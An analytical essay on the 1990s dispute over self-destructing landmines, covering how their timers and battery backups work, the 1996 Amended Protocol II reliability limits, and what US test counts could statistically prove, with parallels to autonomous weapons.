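# The 1990s dispute over self-deactivating landmines and what it shows about reliability claims for autonomous weapons

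## How self-destructing mines work and what was claimed for them

A landmine is an explosive charge, laid on the ground or just under it, that goes off when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near. Most mines cannot turn themselves off, so they stay dangerous after the army that laid them has left. By the early 1990s they were killing and maiming civilians in countries whose wars had ended, and a campaign to ban anti-personnel mines followed. Some governments, including that of the United States, argued that newer mines should stay legal because they blew themselves up or went dead within days or months. The dispute came to include how far this claim about newer mines was true and how anyone could check it. The same questions now arise for weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to select targets.

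Anti-personnel mines kill or wound people on foot. Pressure, a trip wire or a disturbance sets them off. Anti-vehicle mines, which armies mostly call anti-tank mines, disable or destroy vehicles. Their fuzes may respond to the weight of a wheel or track or, without contact, to magnetism, sound, vibration or infrared radiation. In the Second World War, armies developed small anti-personnel mines partly to stop foot soldiers from disabling anti-tank mines, according to the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a study for the American government. The modern form of this practice is the mixed system, a dispenser that lays both kinds at once. An anti-tank mine may also carry an anti-handling device, which sets it off when someone tampers with it.

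A simple mine can still explode generations after a war. In 1960, five mines from the American Civil War were found in Alabama, and all five could still explode. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war, estimated that landmines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The National Research Council warned that this number may include many victims of other unexploded munitions. Mines also prevent refugees from going home across mined land and aid convoys from using mined roads, and farmers may abandon a field just because they suspect it is mined.

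The main dates, for orientation:

- 1980: States adopt the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its Protocol II forbids the use of mines against civilians. It allows remotely delivered mines only if they have a neutralising mechanism or the user can record their location accurately, so a technical exception was in the law from the start.
- 1991: American forces use about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War.
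- 1992: The US Congress suspends exports of anti-personnel mines for a year, and in 1993 extends the suspension by three more.
- February 1996: A new American law sets a one-year ban on the use of anti-personnel mines by US forces, to begin three years later.
- 3 May 1996: CCW members adopt Amended Protocol II, which sets reliability percentages for self-destructing mines.
- December 1997: 122 countries sign the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines with or without self-destruct devices. The United States stays out.

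The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* reported in August 1998 that the Clinton administration wanted an eventual worldwide ban. Until it had alternatives, the administration planned to keep "dumb" mines, which stay active for years, in Korea, and "smart" mines, which have a time limit, for possible combat elsewhere.

### Three ways to put a time limit on a mine

The plainest account of the mechanisms comes from the United States, which was defending them. Its delegation circulated a short technical paper, *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines*, in July 2002, when CCW members were discussing anti-vehicle mines. The paper covers three mechanisms and gives a household comparison for each.

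In self-destruction, a timer runs out and the mine blows up. In self-neutralisation, the timer instead disables the fuze or another component, without an explosion. Self-deactivation needs no timer because the mine depends on a part that runs down irreversibly, usually a battery, and cannot work once that part is exhausted.

All three methods have drawbacks. Self-destruction removes the mine, so a clearance team only has to confirm that nothing is left, but the mine may explode when someone is nearby. Self-neutralisation avoids the explosion and lets an army lift its own mines, fit new fuzes and use them again. However, the body of the mine stays in place, and clearance teams may still have to treat it as hazardous. Self-deactivation also leaves the mine in the field, and it is slow and too imprecise for a commander to plan an advance around the day the battery dies.

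The argument for combining a timer with a battery is that they fail differently. If the timer doesn't act at the right moment, the mine stays lethal, whereas the battery only has to run down. The American delegation therefore treated self-deactivation as a backup that could not fail dangerously, and pointed out that even a nearly perfect timer would leave some chance of a live mine. This is a good engineering argument, provided the mine cannot explode without the battery.

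The delegation said a timer and backup would add less than $20 to the cost of each mine. But by 2001 only the United States, its NATO allies and a few other countries had adopted such devices. The National Research Council reported that other countries gave complexity and price as their reasons for not doing so. The exception some states wanted to write into law therefore covered a small share of the mines then in use.

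### The life of an American scatterable mine

Scatterable mines are delivered by aircraft, artillery shell or ground dispenser, and they usually lie on the surface. The main American types in 1991 were the Gator, an aircraft-delivered system that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and two artillery-fired mines, the anti-personnel ADAM and the anti-tank RAAM. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, later examined how these mines had performed. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) quotes the Army's 1998 field manual on what happens to a scatterable mine from launch to the end of its life.

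To arm, the mine must receive two signals at launch. One is usually physical, such as the spin of the shell, the acceleration, or the separation of the mine from the stack it was packed in. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. Requiring both makes a mine less likely to arm in a storeroom or a soldier's hands.

An arming delay follows, which gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft or vehicle time to get away. ADAM and RAAM mines must settle within 30 seconds of impact to arm. When the delay ends, the mine's circuitry runs a self-test. About 0.5 percent of mines, or five in a field of 1,000, fail the test and blow up immediately.

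The remaining mines are now active, and stay active until something sets them off or their time runs out. Most American systems could be set for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Self-destruction starts at 80 percent of the set time and should be complete at 100 percent. Mines set for 4 hours begin to explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes, 48-hour mines after about 38 hours, and 15-day mines after 12 days. Troops who plan to cross a 4-hour minefield at hour four should therefore find it empty. If the timer fails, the battery is supposed to be dead within 120 days of laying.

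A mine that never receives its electronic signal does not arm, and its clock does not start. It stays on the ground and looks like a mine that failed to self-destruct, but it is a non-hazardous dud, meaning that it never became dangerous. Someone who counts the mines left on a battlefield cannot tell from the count alone which kind of failure left them there.

The manual is also inconsistent. It states that no mines should remain after the set time, then in the next sentence that 2 to 5 percent of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. Soldiers must treat any they find as unexploded ordnance. An explosives expert at the Department of Defense told GAO that the procedure for disposal teams handling Gator duds was to wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus 50 percent, before approaching them, and then normally to blow them up from a distance.

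### Two claims, and the rule behind both

Defenders of advanced mines claimed that the mines stop being dangerous when they are supposed to (the timing claim) and that they react only to the right target (the targeting claim). The two claims need different evidence.

The Department of Defense put numbers on the timing claim, telling GAO that self-destruction worked 99.99 percent of the time, failing once in 10,000 mines, and that the battery backup was more than 99.999 percent reliable. If the two fail independently, about one mine in a billion would stay live. They might not, since a bad production batch could in principle affect both, although the most obvious shared fault, a flat battery, would leave the mine dead. In the same year, the American delegation in Geneva put the reliability of self-destruction alone at 99.9999 percent, or one failure in a million. The hundredfold difference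 between the two failure rates suggests that the exact rate was less certain than the precise figures implied.

The delegation also argued that risk to civilians should be measured in mine-years rather than by the number of mines, because the danger grows with the time each mine stays active. By that measure, one mine that stays active for 30 years is as bad as 730 mines that each stay active for 15 days. The United States calculated that mines built to the 1996 treaty standard cut the risk to civilians by 99.6 percent.

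This argument has some merit, because a mine that explodes in its second week cannot kill a farmer ten years later, and the ban campaign was most concerned about such deaths. But counting mine-years weights every active day equally. The measure omits where the mines fell, how many people were walking there, and what sets a mine off.

The same American paper includes an example of that last gap, a Reuters report from July 2002 about a bus in the Afghan province of Bamiyan. Villagers had told the driver to take a detour because of old mines. The bus hit one anyway, and 13 passengers died. The delegation used the case to argue for limits on how long mines last, and a timer would have saved those passengers from a mine laid years before. It would not have helped if the mine had been a day old, because a loaded bus can set off a weight-sensitive fuze just as a military vehicle does.

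Under the rule of distinction, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts it, the parties to a war must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A related rule bans any weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. Some things, such as a warship or a military radar, are military objectives by nature. Most others become so only through their use, and can lose that status within an hour. Likewise, a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains it.

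Target discrimination is narrower than distinction. It is a weapon's technical ability to respond to some objects or people and not to others. A fuze that ignores anything lighter than a truck has this ability, but it cannot detect whether the truck is carrying ammunition or civilians, which is a question of distinction. A mine could therefore pass every test of its fuze and still kill the wrong people, so evidence for the targeting claim has to cover what the sensor cannot measure as well as what it can.

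The timer also affects distinction. In the ICRC's view, an attack with a weapon of this kind begins when a person activates it, and that person must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and the whole active period. Amended Protocol II treats mines similarly, applying several of the rules on attacks when the mines are laid. A commander can hope to foresee conditions over four hours, but not over thirty years.

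### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI. According to the ICRC, its sensors detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, weight, shape or movement, and the weapon applies force when the reading fits a general "target profile". Mines work this way, and the ICRC lists them alongside certain missile-defence guns and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and Neil Davison, a senior adviser there, calls them "rudimentary". Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the comparison holds because the victim or the vehicle triggers the strike. The person who set the weapon does not know whom it will hit, or when.

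The ICRC (2016) deliberately used a wide definition. It saw an advantage in including some weapons already in service, which gives lawyers and diplomats a record of real use to examine.

American policy treats mines differently, though its definition of an autonomous weapon is nearly identical. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* quotes the January 2023 directive, under which an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Mines seem to fit this definition, yet the directive does not apply to them, and neither did the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The disagreement is weaker than it looks, because the 2023 directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. Exclusion therefore means that other rules govern something, not that the department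 considers it non-autonomous. No treaty settles the matter either. CCW members ended their latest round of talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking and no firm commitment to binding rules, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

A better objection is that the word "select" overstates what a pressure plate does. The plate registers a load without searching for, comparing or tracking anything. A target classifier, the software that sorts what a sensor picks up into targets and everything else, does at least some of those things. This difference affects how much engineers can learn from testing. A mine's clock and battery behave in much the same way whether a tank or a school bus is approaching, so engineers can learn a good deal about them by laying thousands of mines on a proving ground and waiting. A classifier's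 error rate, however, depends on what comes into view and how closely that resembles what its makers tested it on.

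## The 1996 treaty standard for self-destructing mines

Amended Protocol II turned the timing claim into two legal limits. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. The earliest draft was far stricter. Governments negotiated the percentages, the deadlines and the length of the grace period until they adopted the protocol on 3 May 1996. The protocol has no procedure for checking whether a mine meets the limits.

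### Who wanted a ban and who wanted a timer

France started the review of the CCW in 1993. Government experts prepared it under a Swedish diplomat, Johan Molander, who also presided over the conference. Delegates met in Vienna from 25 September to 13 October 1995, then in Geneva for a week in January 1996 and two more weeks in April and May. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government could hold up a limit it disliked. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) collects the speeches and working papers.

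Several governments told the Vienna meeting that they would prefer a ban. Sweden had already proposed banning anti-personnel mines, and Norway, Denmark and Ireland also argued for this. Mexico wanted to prohibit all mines, including their manufacture and transfer. As a fallback, Norway and Denmark proposed restricting mines without self-destruct mechanisms, and Norway asked for a fixed limit in days. Sweden listed five fallback measures, none of which was a timer. Its highest priority after a ban was that clearance teams should be able to detect every anti-personnel mine.

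The United States and Denmark drafted restrictions on mines in the expert talks, and Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom joined them in a later proposal. The rule that emerged from these talks allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines without timers only in fenced and guarded areas. Germany and Japan supported this approach in Vienna.

Countries that resisted the technical limits were mostly concerned about money and capability. Japan accepted the rule but wanted a transition period for existing mines, for technical and financial reasons. Russia proposed a looser failure limit and up to 15 years to comply. Ukraine wanted up to 10 years for older scatterable mines that had a timer but no backup. Pakistan, with China, Cuba and Iran, proposed an article on technical assistance, and one disputed clause in the experts' draft would have given developing countries the technology for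 free.

In October 1995, China also proposed exempting self-destructing mines from the ban on undetectable anti-personnel mines. Mines whose self-destruct timers had failed would then have been the hardest for clearance teams to find. The conference did not accept the proposal, and the final rule on detectability covers all anti-personnel mines.

### How the limits loosened

The table shows the two limits in each draft. The last two columns apply these limits to 10,000 activated mines, assuming that as many fail as the draft allows. The 1995 drafts specified a backup with a reliability of "1 in every 1,000 surviving mines", which presumably means that at most 1 in 1,000 of the mines the timer failed to destroy could still work.

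| Draft | May fail to self-destruct | May still work later | Unexploded, of 10,000 | Still live, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, January 1995 | 1 in 1,000, within 7 to 90 days | 1 in 1,000 of survivors, after 30 to 365 days | 10 | 0.01 |
| Conference, October 1995 | 5 in 100, within 30 days | 1 in 1,000 of survivors, after 120 or 200 days | 500 | 0.5 |
| Russia, October 1995 (scatterable mines) | 10 in 100, within 30 days | No figure | 1,000 | No limit |
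| Ukraine, January 1996 | 5 in 100, within 30 days | 1 in 10 of survivors, after 120 days | 500 | 50 |
| France, Russia, United Kingdom and United States, January 1996 | 5 in 100, within 30 days | 1 in 1,000 of all activated mines, after 120 days | 500 | 10 |
| Adopted text, May 1996 | 10 in 100, within 30 days | 1 in 1,000 of all activated mines, after 120 days | 1,000 | 10 |

The joint draft of January 1996 kept the phrase "one in one thousand" but applied it to all activated mines instead of only those that failed to self-destruct, which allowed twenty times as many live mines as the October draft. A week later, Molander's text listed 5 and 10 percent as alternative limits on the self-destruct timer's failure rate. By 25 April only the 10 percent limit remained, which Russia had asked for in October.

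If its own figures were right, the United States would have met either limit. The Department of Defense later claimed one timer failure in 10,000 mines, and the treaty allows a rate a thousand times higher. Even the 2 to 5 percent in the Army's field manual would have passed. *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study the ICRC commissioned before the last session, criticized many governments for wanting the protocol to fit the weapons they already had. The change from 5 to 10 percent is consistent with that criticism.

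### What the text requires

The treaty's technical annex, printed in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), sets the limits. It requires mines to be "designed and constructed" so that "no more than 10% of activated mines will fail to self-destruct" within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature. With both mechanisms, at most one activated mine in a thousand may still "function as a mine" 120 days after laying.

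The protocol defines fifteen terms, but "activated" isn't one of them. It most naturally means that a mine has armed, which excludes non-hazardous duds. This matters when checking the limit by counting unexploded mines. Suppose an army scatters 10,500 mines, 500 never arm, and 1,000 of the other 10,000 fail to self-destruct. The army has kept within the 10 percent limit, yet a clearance team will find 1,500 unexploded mines, or about 14 percent of those delivered. To check compliance, the team would have to find out how many of the 1,500 had armed.

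The phrase "designed and constructed" also narrows the duty. It seems to cover failures caused by poor design or manufacture better than those caused by the crew, such as when a well-made mine fails because it was dropped from the wrong height.

The limits apply to some mines and not to others:

- Scatterable anti-personnel mines must always meet both limits, unless a state has deferred.
- Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet them only outside marked areas. Inside a fenced and guarded area an army may use mines with no timer at all, provided it clears them before leaving or hands the area to another state's forces that accept the duty. Enemy action that drives the army out suspends these duties.
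- Mines that throw fragments in one direction, over an arc of less than 90 degrees, may go without the fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them stays close and keeps civilians out.
- Scatterable anti-vehicle mines need a timer and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and no percentage applies. Molander's January draft did not have that phrase.

The deferral was a second concession. Governments had suggested anything from 3 to 17 years, Molander proposed 8, and the conference settled on a maximum of 9. A state could claim the deferral only when it accepted the protocol, and only for mines made before the protocol entered into force. The protocol could not enter into force until six months after twenty states had accepted it. The nine years ran from its entry into force, so a full deferral would last until at least November 2005.

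A deferring state had to minimize its use of such mines as far as feasible and could not transfer them. Its scatterable anti-personnel mines had to meet either the self-destruct or the self-deactivation requirement, so the state could lawfully use mines with a timer and no backup. If 10 percent of the timers failed, 1,000 of every 10,000 activated mines could stay live indefinitely, a hundred times what the full standard allows after 120 days.

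### What the backup has to achieve

Under the full standard, 10,000 activated mines may leave 1,000 unexploded after 30 days and 10 that still work after 120 days. The backup must therefore disable at least 990 of the 1,000 mines whose timers failed. The share of mines still live is the timer's failure rate multiplied by the backup's failure rate among those same mines:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

So the backup may fail in at most 1 in 100 of the mines whose timers have failed. A more reliable timer loosens this limit. If the timer fails in 5 percent of mines, the backup may fail in up to 1 in 50 of those mines, and if the timer fails in 1 percent, the backup may fail in up to 1 in 10.

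A manufacturer would probably find it easier to test the backup on ordinary mines than to collect 1,000 with broken timers. Suppose the backup fails in one of every 100 ordinary mines tested. That rate applies to mines with broken timers only if the two mechanisms fail independently. If they do, a batch of 10,000 mines has 100 bad backups, and on average 10 of those are in mines with broken timers, which just meets the limit.

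But if one fault, perhaps a bad component or an assembly error, disables both mechanisms, all 100 bad backups could be in mines whose timers have also failed. The batch would then leave 100 live mines, ten times the limit, even though the timer still fails in 10 percent of mines and the backup in 1 percent. Testing the two parts separately would not reveal the problem. Finding it would require testing large numbers of complete mines and examining those that failed to explode.

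A battery backup makes a shared cause less likely, but the annex does not require any evidence on the point.

### No procedure for checking

Governments did argue about verification, but mainly about how armies used mines. The experts sent three rival schemes to Vienna:

- Russia proposed a commission of member states that would consider annual reports.
- China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted each state to monitor itself and report.
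- Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway and the United States proposed a commission that would investigate suspected violations at any member's request unless two thirds of those voting objected. It could send experts to the site.

According to the United Nations papers, one group of countries rejected the idea of verification for the protocol. Spain, speaking for the European Union, told the Vienna meeting that the protocol would be neither credible nor effective without efficient verification.

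The day before the conference adopted the text, the United States circulated a revised plan for an optional annex. States that accepted it would have let in teams of up to ten experts with mine detectors and portable X-ray machines, who could take away samples of mines. The plan came closer to a technical check than any of the other schemes, but it covered complaints about the use of mines, such as an unmarked minefield. The adopted protocol does not include it. A few samples can show that a mine has a timer, but showing that nine timers in ten work takes a large number.

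The protocol as adopted requires states to hold an annual conference and submit annual reports on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. They must also consult one another about problems and provide criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the rules. The annex does not specify how many mines a state must test, in what ground or weather, who should observe the tests, or what should happen to a batch that fails.

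A minor provision requires new mines to be marked with their country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. A clearance team that found a live mine after 120 days could in principle trace it to its batch. But the limit allows 1 live mine in 1,000, so a single find doesn't show that the batch exceeded it unless the team also knows how many mines of that batch armed and what happened to them. Only the army that laid the mines is likely to have much of that information. In practice, the evidence for compliance came from states' own trials, such as those the United States held on its proving grounds.

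### The ICRC's objections and the case for the standard

Speaking for the ICRC, Cornelio Sommaruga told the Vienna meeting he doubted that self-destructing mines could achieve an acceptable failure rate or that anyone would verify their reliability internationally. He also feared that commanders would lay more of these mines if they thought them safer. Ireland added that they might be just as hard to clear as simple mines.

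The ICRC's 1996 study gave this argument a number. Its main author was Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had been the United Nations' senior demining adviser. For civilians to be acceptably safe, he wrote, self-destruct fuzes must be 99.6 percent reliable, because humanitarian clearance operations achieve that level. Otherwise clearance teams have to search the ground as slowly and expensively as if it held ordinary mines. (The American mine-years calculation also produced 99.6 percent, but it measured a reduction in risk over time and has no connection with this figure.)

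For 10,000 activated mines, Blagden's criterion allows 40 failures. The treaty allows 1,000 unexploded mines at 30 days, 25 times the criterion's limit, but only 10 working mines at 120 days. On paper, then, the full standard meets the criterion, and the objection to it has to rest on something else.

One of these is that a deactivated mine is still there. Up to 990 of the 1,000 unexploded mines should be dead after 120 days, but they look the same as the 10 live ones, so a farmer can't use the land until somebody clears it. Blagden's point about clearance costs holds even if every backup works as required.

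The figure of 99.9 percent may not hold in the field. The ICRC study accepted that a timer with a battery backup would make a very high share of mines harmless, but only if most or all mines had both, factories kept strict quality control, and soldiers laid the mines correctly. It observed that manufacturers calculated dud rates from the reliability of the components, without accounting for the people who set the fuzes and fly the aircraft. It also cited an American contractor's report of self-destructing mines that had outlasted their time limit in Kuwait. The study noted that no government had proposed a system to enforce production standards, and that many opposed even investigations of suspected illegal use.

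Cost was also a problem, because poor armies and insurgents could keep buying from the estimated 100 million long-lived mines in the world's stockpiles.

The case for the standard is that an imperfect rule accepted by the major military powers is better than none. Molander made a similar point in his opening speech, saying that no rule of war would hold unless it balanced military and humanitarian needs. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States took part in the final session as members. Without a new protocol, they would have stayed under the 1980 rule, which did not require timers.

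The arithmetic supports this argument even if the mines are much less reliable than the treaty requires. Suppose the timer fails in 20 percent of mines and the backup fails in 10 percent of those. Of 10,000 activated mines, 200 would stay live, whereas without either mechanism every unexploded mine would. An army would have to lay about fifty times as many self-destructing mines to leave the same number live. Sommaruga reasonably feared that armies would lay more mines, but an increase that large seems unlikely. His concern is stronger for the first days after laying, when every mine is live and doubling the number of mines roughly doubles the danger.

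The 1996 standard compares less well with a ban than with the 1980 rule. Sommaruga argued that a ban would be easier to monitor than complex technical limits, and he was clearly right. Any newly laid anti-personnel mine is evidence of a violation under a ban, but the 1996 standard allows one mine in 1,000 to remain live after 120 days, so a live mine found on day 121 may be legal.

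## The American proving-ground tests and what they could prove

Amended Protocol II left each government to test its own mines. Over 14 years the United States tested nearly 67,000 self-destructing mines on proving grounds and reported that none remained live. This is strong evidence that the timers failed in fewer than one mine in 10,000, at least under test conditions, but it cannot support the one-in-a-million figure that American diplomats also used. Other military records gave failure rates of 2 to 12 percent for the same family of mines, partly because their definitions of failure differed.

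### The claims from 1997 to 2004

The first count of test results appeared on 17 September 1997, the day President Clinton explained why the United States would not sign the Mine Ban Treaty. According to the White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997), a fact sheet defending mixed systems, only one of 32,000 anti-personnel mines tested had missed its self-destruct time, exploding an hour late. The White House also said the battery backup was more than 99.99 percent reliable in making mines inert within 90 days.

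The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), which recommended that the Senate approve the treaty, gives the same count. It puts the rate of self-destruction on or before the set time at 99.99 percent, and the rate of self-deactivation within 120 days at 99.9999 percent.

In July 2002 the United States gave other CCW members a larger count, reporting that it had tested 35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines "under full range of conditions" and that none was live after 15 days. The Department of Defense said the reliability figures it gave GAO, 99.99 percent for the timer and over 99.999 percent for the battery, came from these tests. The U.S. delegation gave a higher figure for the timer, 99.9999 percent. The Senate committee had given that same figure for the battery four years earlier, so the delegation may have attached it to the wrong mechanism.

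By 2004 the U.S. government had come to claim a perfect test record. Its *Landmine Policy White Paper* (2004) reported no self-destruct failures in tests of more than 67,000 mines, and described the mechanism's unreliability in activated mines as "statistically too low to measure". The State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions on the New United States Landmine Policy* (2004) also reported zero failures.

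The account no longer included the late mine from 1997, probably because the government had switched from counting mines that missed their set time to counting mines still live after 15 days. By the later criterion, a mine set for four hours could explode on the tenth day and still count as a success. This is lenient, since the Senate committee reported that the vast majority of American self-destructing mines had a four-hour setting and only 5 percent of the inventory offered a 15-day setting.

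### What a test with no failures can show

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, because a rare fault may not turn up in the sample. Suppose that every mine has the same small chance *p* of failing, and that one failure makes no other more likely. The chance that all of *n* mines work is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

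(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. The value 3/*n* is a 95 percent confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results. If the true rate were higher, the chance of testing *n* mines without a failure would be less than one in twenty.

The two American counts add up to 66,258 mines, so the bound is 3/66,258, or about 1 failure in 22,000. That supports the claim of 99.99 percent. The count for each type of mine also supports it alone, though barely, with bounds of about 1 in 11,700 for the anti-personnel mines and 1 in 10,400 for the anti-vehicle mines.

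The table shows how many failure-free trials it takes to support each reliability figure. The last column gives the chance of seeing no failures in 66,258 trials if mines failed at the stated rate.

| Reliability | Failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Chance of a clean result in 66,258 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (treaty limit for the timer) | 1 in 10 | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99.6% (humanitarian clearance) | 1 in 250 | 750 | Practically zero |
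| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 52% |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 94% |

A timer that failed once in 100,000 times would have passed the whole test programme without a failure about half the time. The tests therefore cannot distinguish such a timer from one that is ten times better. To support a failure rate of one in a million from test results alone, the government would have had to test about 45 times as many mines. The white paper's phrase "statistically too low to measure" is true only in the sense that 67,000 mines were too few to measure the failure rate.

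Counting the late mine as a failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. On the 1997 figures alone, the bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 6,700, slightly too high to support the claim of 99.99 percent reliability. If no other mine in the full 66,258 was late, the bound is about 1 in 14,000, which is low enough to support it.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The calculation treats every mine as an independent trial. But factories make mines in lots, and one bad component can spoil a whole lot. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 66,258 mines came from 100 lots and that any fault affected every mine in its lot. The tests would then amount to 100 independent trials, and as many as 3 percent of lots could be bad. The real programme was presumably somewhere between these extremes. The strength of its evidence depends on how many lots the testers sampled, and neither the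 delegation's paper nor the white paper gives that number.

Adding up different models also assumes that they fail alike. If 8,000 of the mines were of one model, their clean record alone would give an upper bound of only about 1 in 2,700 on that model's failure rate. The Department of Defense had a good reason to pool the models. It told GAO that all American mines had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design since 1970. GAO concluded from this that a failure seen in one model could occur in the others. Both inferences are reasonable, so a pooled estimate has to count the failures as well as the successes of every model.

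The test results also apply to the mines an army uses only if those mines are as good as the ones tested. According to the white paper, manufacturers had to test the electronics of every mine before the government accepted it, which should have caught many production faults. Ageing is harder to rule out. The American delegation put the usual shelf life of mines at about 30 years and noted that systems from the 1970s could be near the end of theirs. Tests of new mines would provide little evidence of how reliable those older ones were.

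Finally, the test conditions must resemble those in war. The white paper lists shock, vibration, high and low humidity, high and low temperature, and exposure to salt and sulphuric acid. But GAO found warnings in the Army's own manuals that reliability falls on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15 percent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges, and snow can tilt a mine so that its anti-handling device sets it off early. Most of these problems make the mine less effective or stop it from arming, and need not affect its clock.

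Cold can affect the timer, however. The M86 is a hand-laid anti-personnel mine for special forces, adapted from the artillery-fired ADAM. Its Army manual, *TM 9-1345-203-12*, tells soldiers not to use it below −25°F (about −32°C), where it may explode within five minutes or later than its programmed time. The timer's reliability figure therefore applies only when soldiers use the mine within the stated range of conditions.

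### Failures in other military records

GAO asked for records of reliability tests on ADAM, RAAM and Gator mines from before the 1991 war, and the Department of Defense did not supply any. It did supply later records, which documented problems in eight self-destructing systems:

- **RAAM:** An Army study of July 2000 put the dud rate of this artillery-fired anti-tank mine at over 7 percent with short-duration fuzes and over 10 percent with long-duration ones.
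- **Volcano:** In a test of this ground- and helicopter-launched system, 66 of 564 mines failed, or about 12 percent. GAO itemised only 32 of the failures: 24 non-hazardous duds, 6 mines that exploded early, 1 that exploded late, and 1 hazardous dud.
- **ADAM:** The Army suspended one lot after it failed a test of stockpiled ammunition.
- **SLAM:** This small hand-laid munition did not self-destruct at the selected time. The department suspended its use during the investigation and told troops "never to approach an M2 SLAM that has been armed".

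The Army's field manual also gave the figure of 2 to 5 percent for scatterable mines that fail to self-destruct as intended.

The department replied to GAO that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded munitions, and so implied that mines failed more often than they did. This criticism may be fair of GAO's long discussion of cluster bomblets, but it does not discredit these four cases, because they all concern mines and come from the department's own files.

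### How far the definitions explain the difference

Separating failures to arm from failures to self-destruct resolves much of the conflict. GAO reported that 99 percent of Gator mines survived hitting the ground in tests, and that 97 percent of the surviving anti-tank mines and 95 percent of the surviving anti-personnel mines armed. At these rates, 10 of every 1,000 anti-personnel mines released would break and about 50 more would never arm, leaving about 60 on the ground even if every timer worked. For anti-tank mines, the number is about 40.

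A dud rate of 4 to 6 percent is thus compatible with a timer that never fails. Failure to arm also accounts for 24 of the 32 itemised Volcano failures, and it may explain much, but probably not all, of the RAAM rate. RAAM mines with long-duration fuzes failed more often than those with short ones, and timer length should not affect arming, though the two versions could also have differed in age or manufacture.

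The field manual's figure of 2 to 5 percent is harder to reconcile with the tests. If that share of armed mines had failed to self-destruct on the proving ground, the testers would have found 1,300 to 3,300 live mines among the 66,258, but they reported none. Either the manual's figure includes mines that never armed, or the mines performed far worse in the field, or the manual's writers chose a cautious number to protect soldiers. The first explanation is plausible, although a soldier reading the manual would naturally take the figure to mean mines that might explode.

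Human Rights Watch (2004), which campaigned for a ban, read the records in the way least favourable to the government. It treated the 2 to 5 percent as failures of the self-destruct mechanism and added a further failure rate of up to 10 percent for mines that fail to arm. On this reading, as many as 145 of every 1,000 mines could remain intact, and up to 45 of those could have armed. The proving-ground tests count against only the figure of 45.

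The hazardous Volcano dud cannot be explained as a failure to arm. If live mines occurred at a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 564 mines would have about a 1 in 18 chance of producing at least one. That is unlikely but not surprising, especially since GAO was selecting problems from the records of eight systems. At a rate of one in a million, the chance would be about 1 in 1,800, and even all 66,258 trials together would have only about a 1 in 16 chance of producing a live mine.

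It is also unclear how this dud fits with the official count of zero. The Volcano test may not have been part of the 67,000, or the testers may have destroyed the mine before the fifteenth day. The mine may also have failed to explode when triggered, which is a different fault from a failed timer. One Gator anti-tank mine, for example, did not explode when triggered but went off when someone picked it up and shook it. A count of live mines after 15 days does not measure how many were in that condition on the first day.

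### The case for the battery

The rule of three limits only what a count of successes can prove. The American argument is much stronger when it relies on how the device works. According to the white paper, an activated mine cannot fail to self-deactivate, because the backup works by running down.

Poor workmanship usually makes this backup act sooner. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee pointed out that a country with low manufacturing standards might produce mines that stopped working earlier than planned, which would be a military problem but not a danger to civilians. The delegation in Geneva compared the mechanism to a flashlight and described it as very reliable even with weak quality control. Some mines, such as the M86, also blow themselves up if their electronics malfunction or their battery voltage falls too low.

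The tests and the battery together make even the highest American reliability figures believable, if those figures refer to both mechanisms. If the timer fails at its confidence bound of 1 in 22,000, the battery has to disable about 98 percent of the mines with failed timers for the total to be one in a million. The U.S. Department of Defense later put the chance of a mine staying active after its set period at 6 in 1 million, which would require the battery to disable only about 87 percent. Both requirements are modest because the battery disables a mine by running down.

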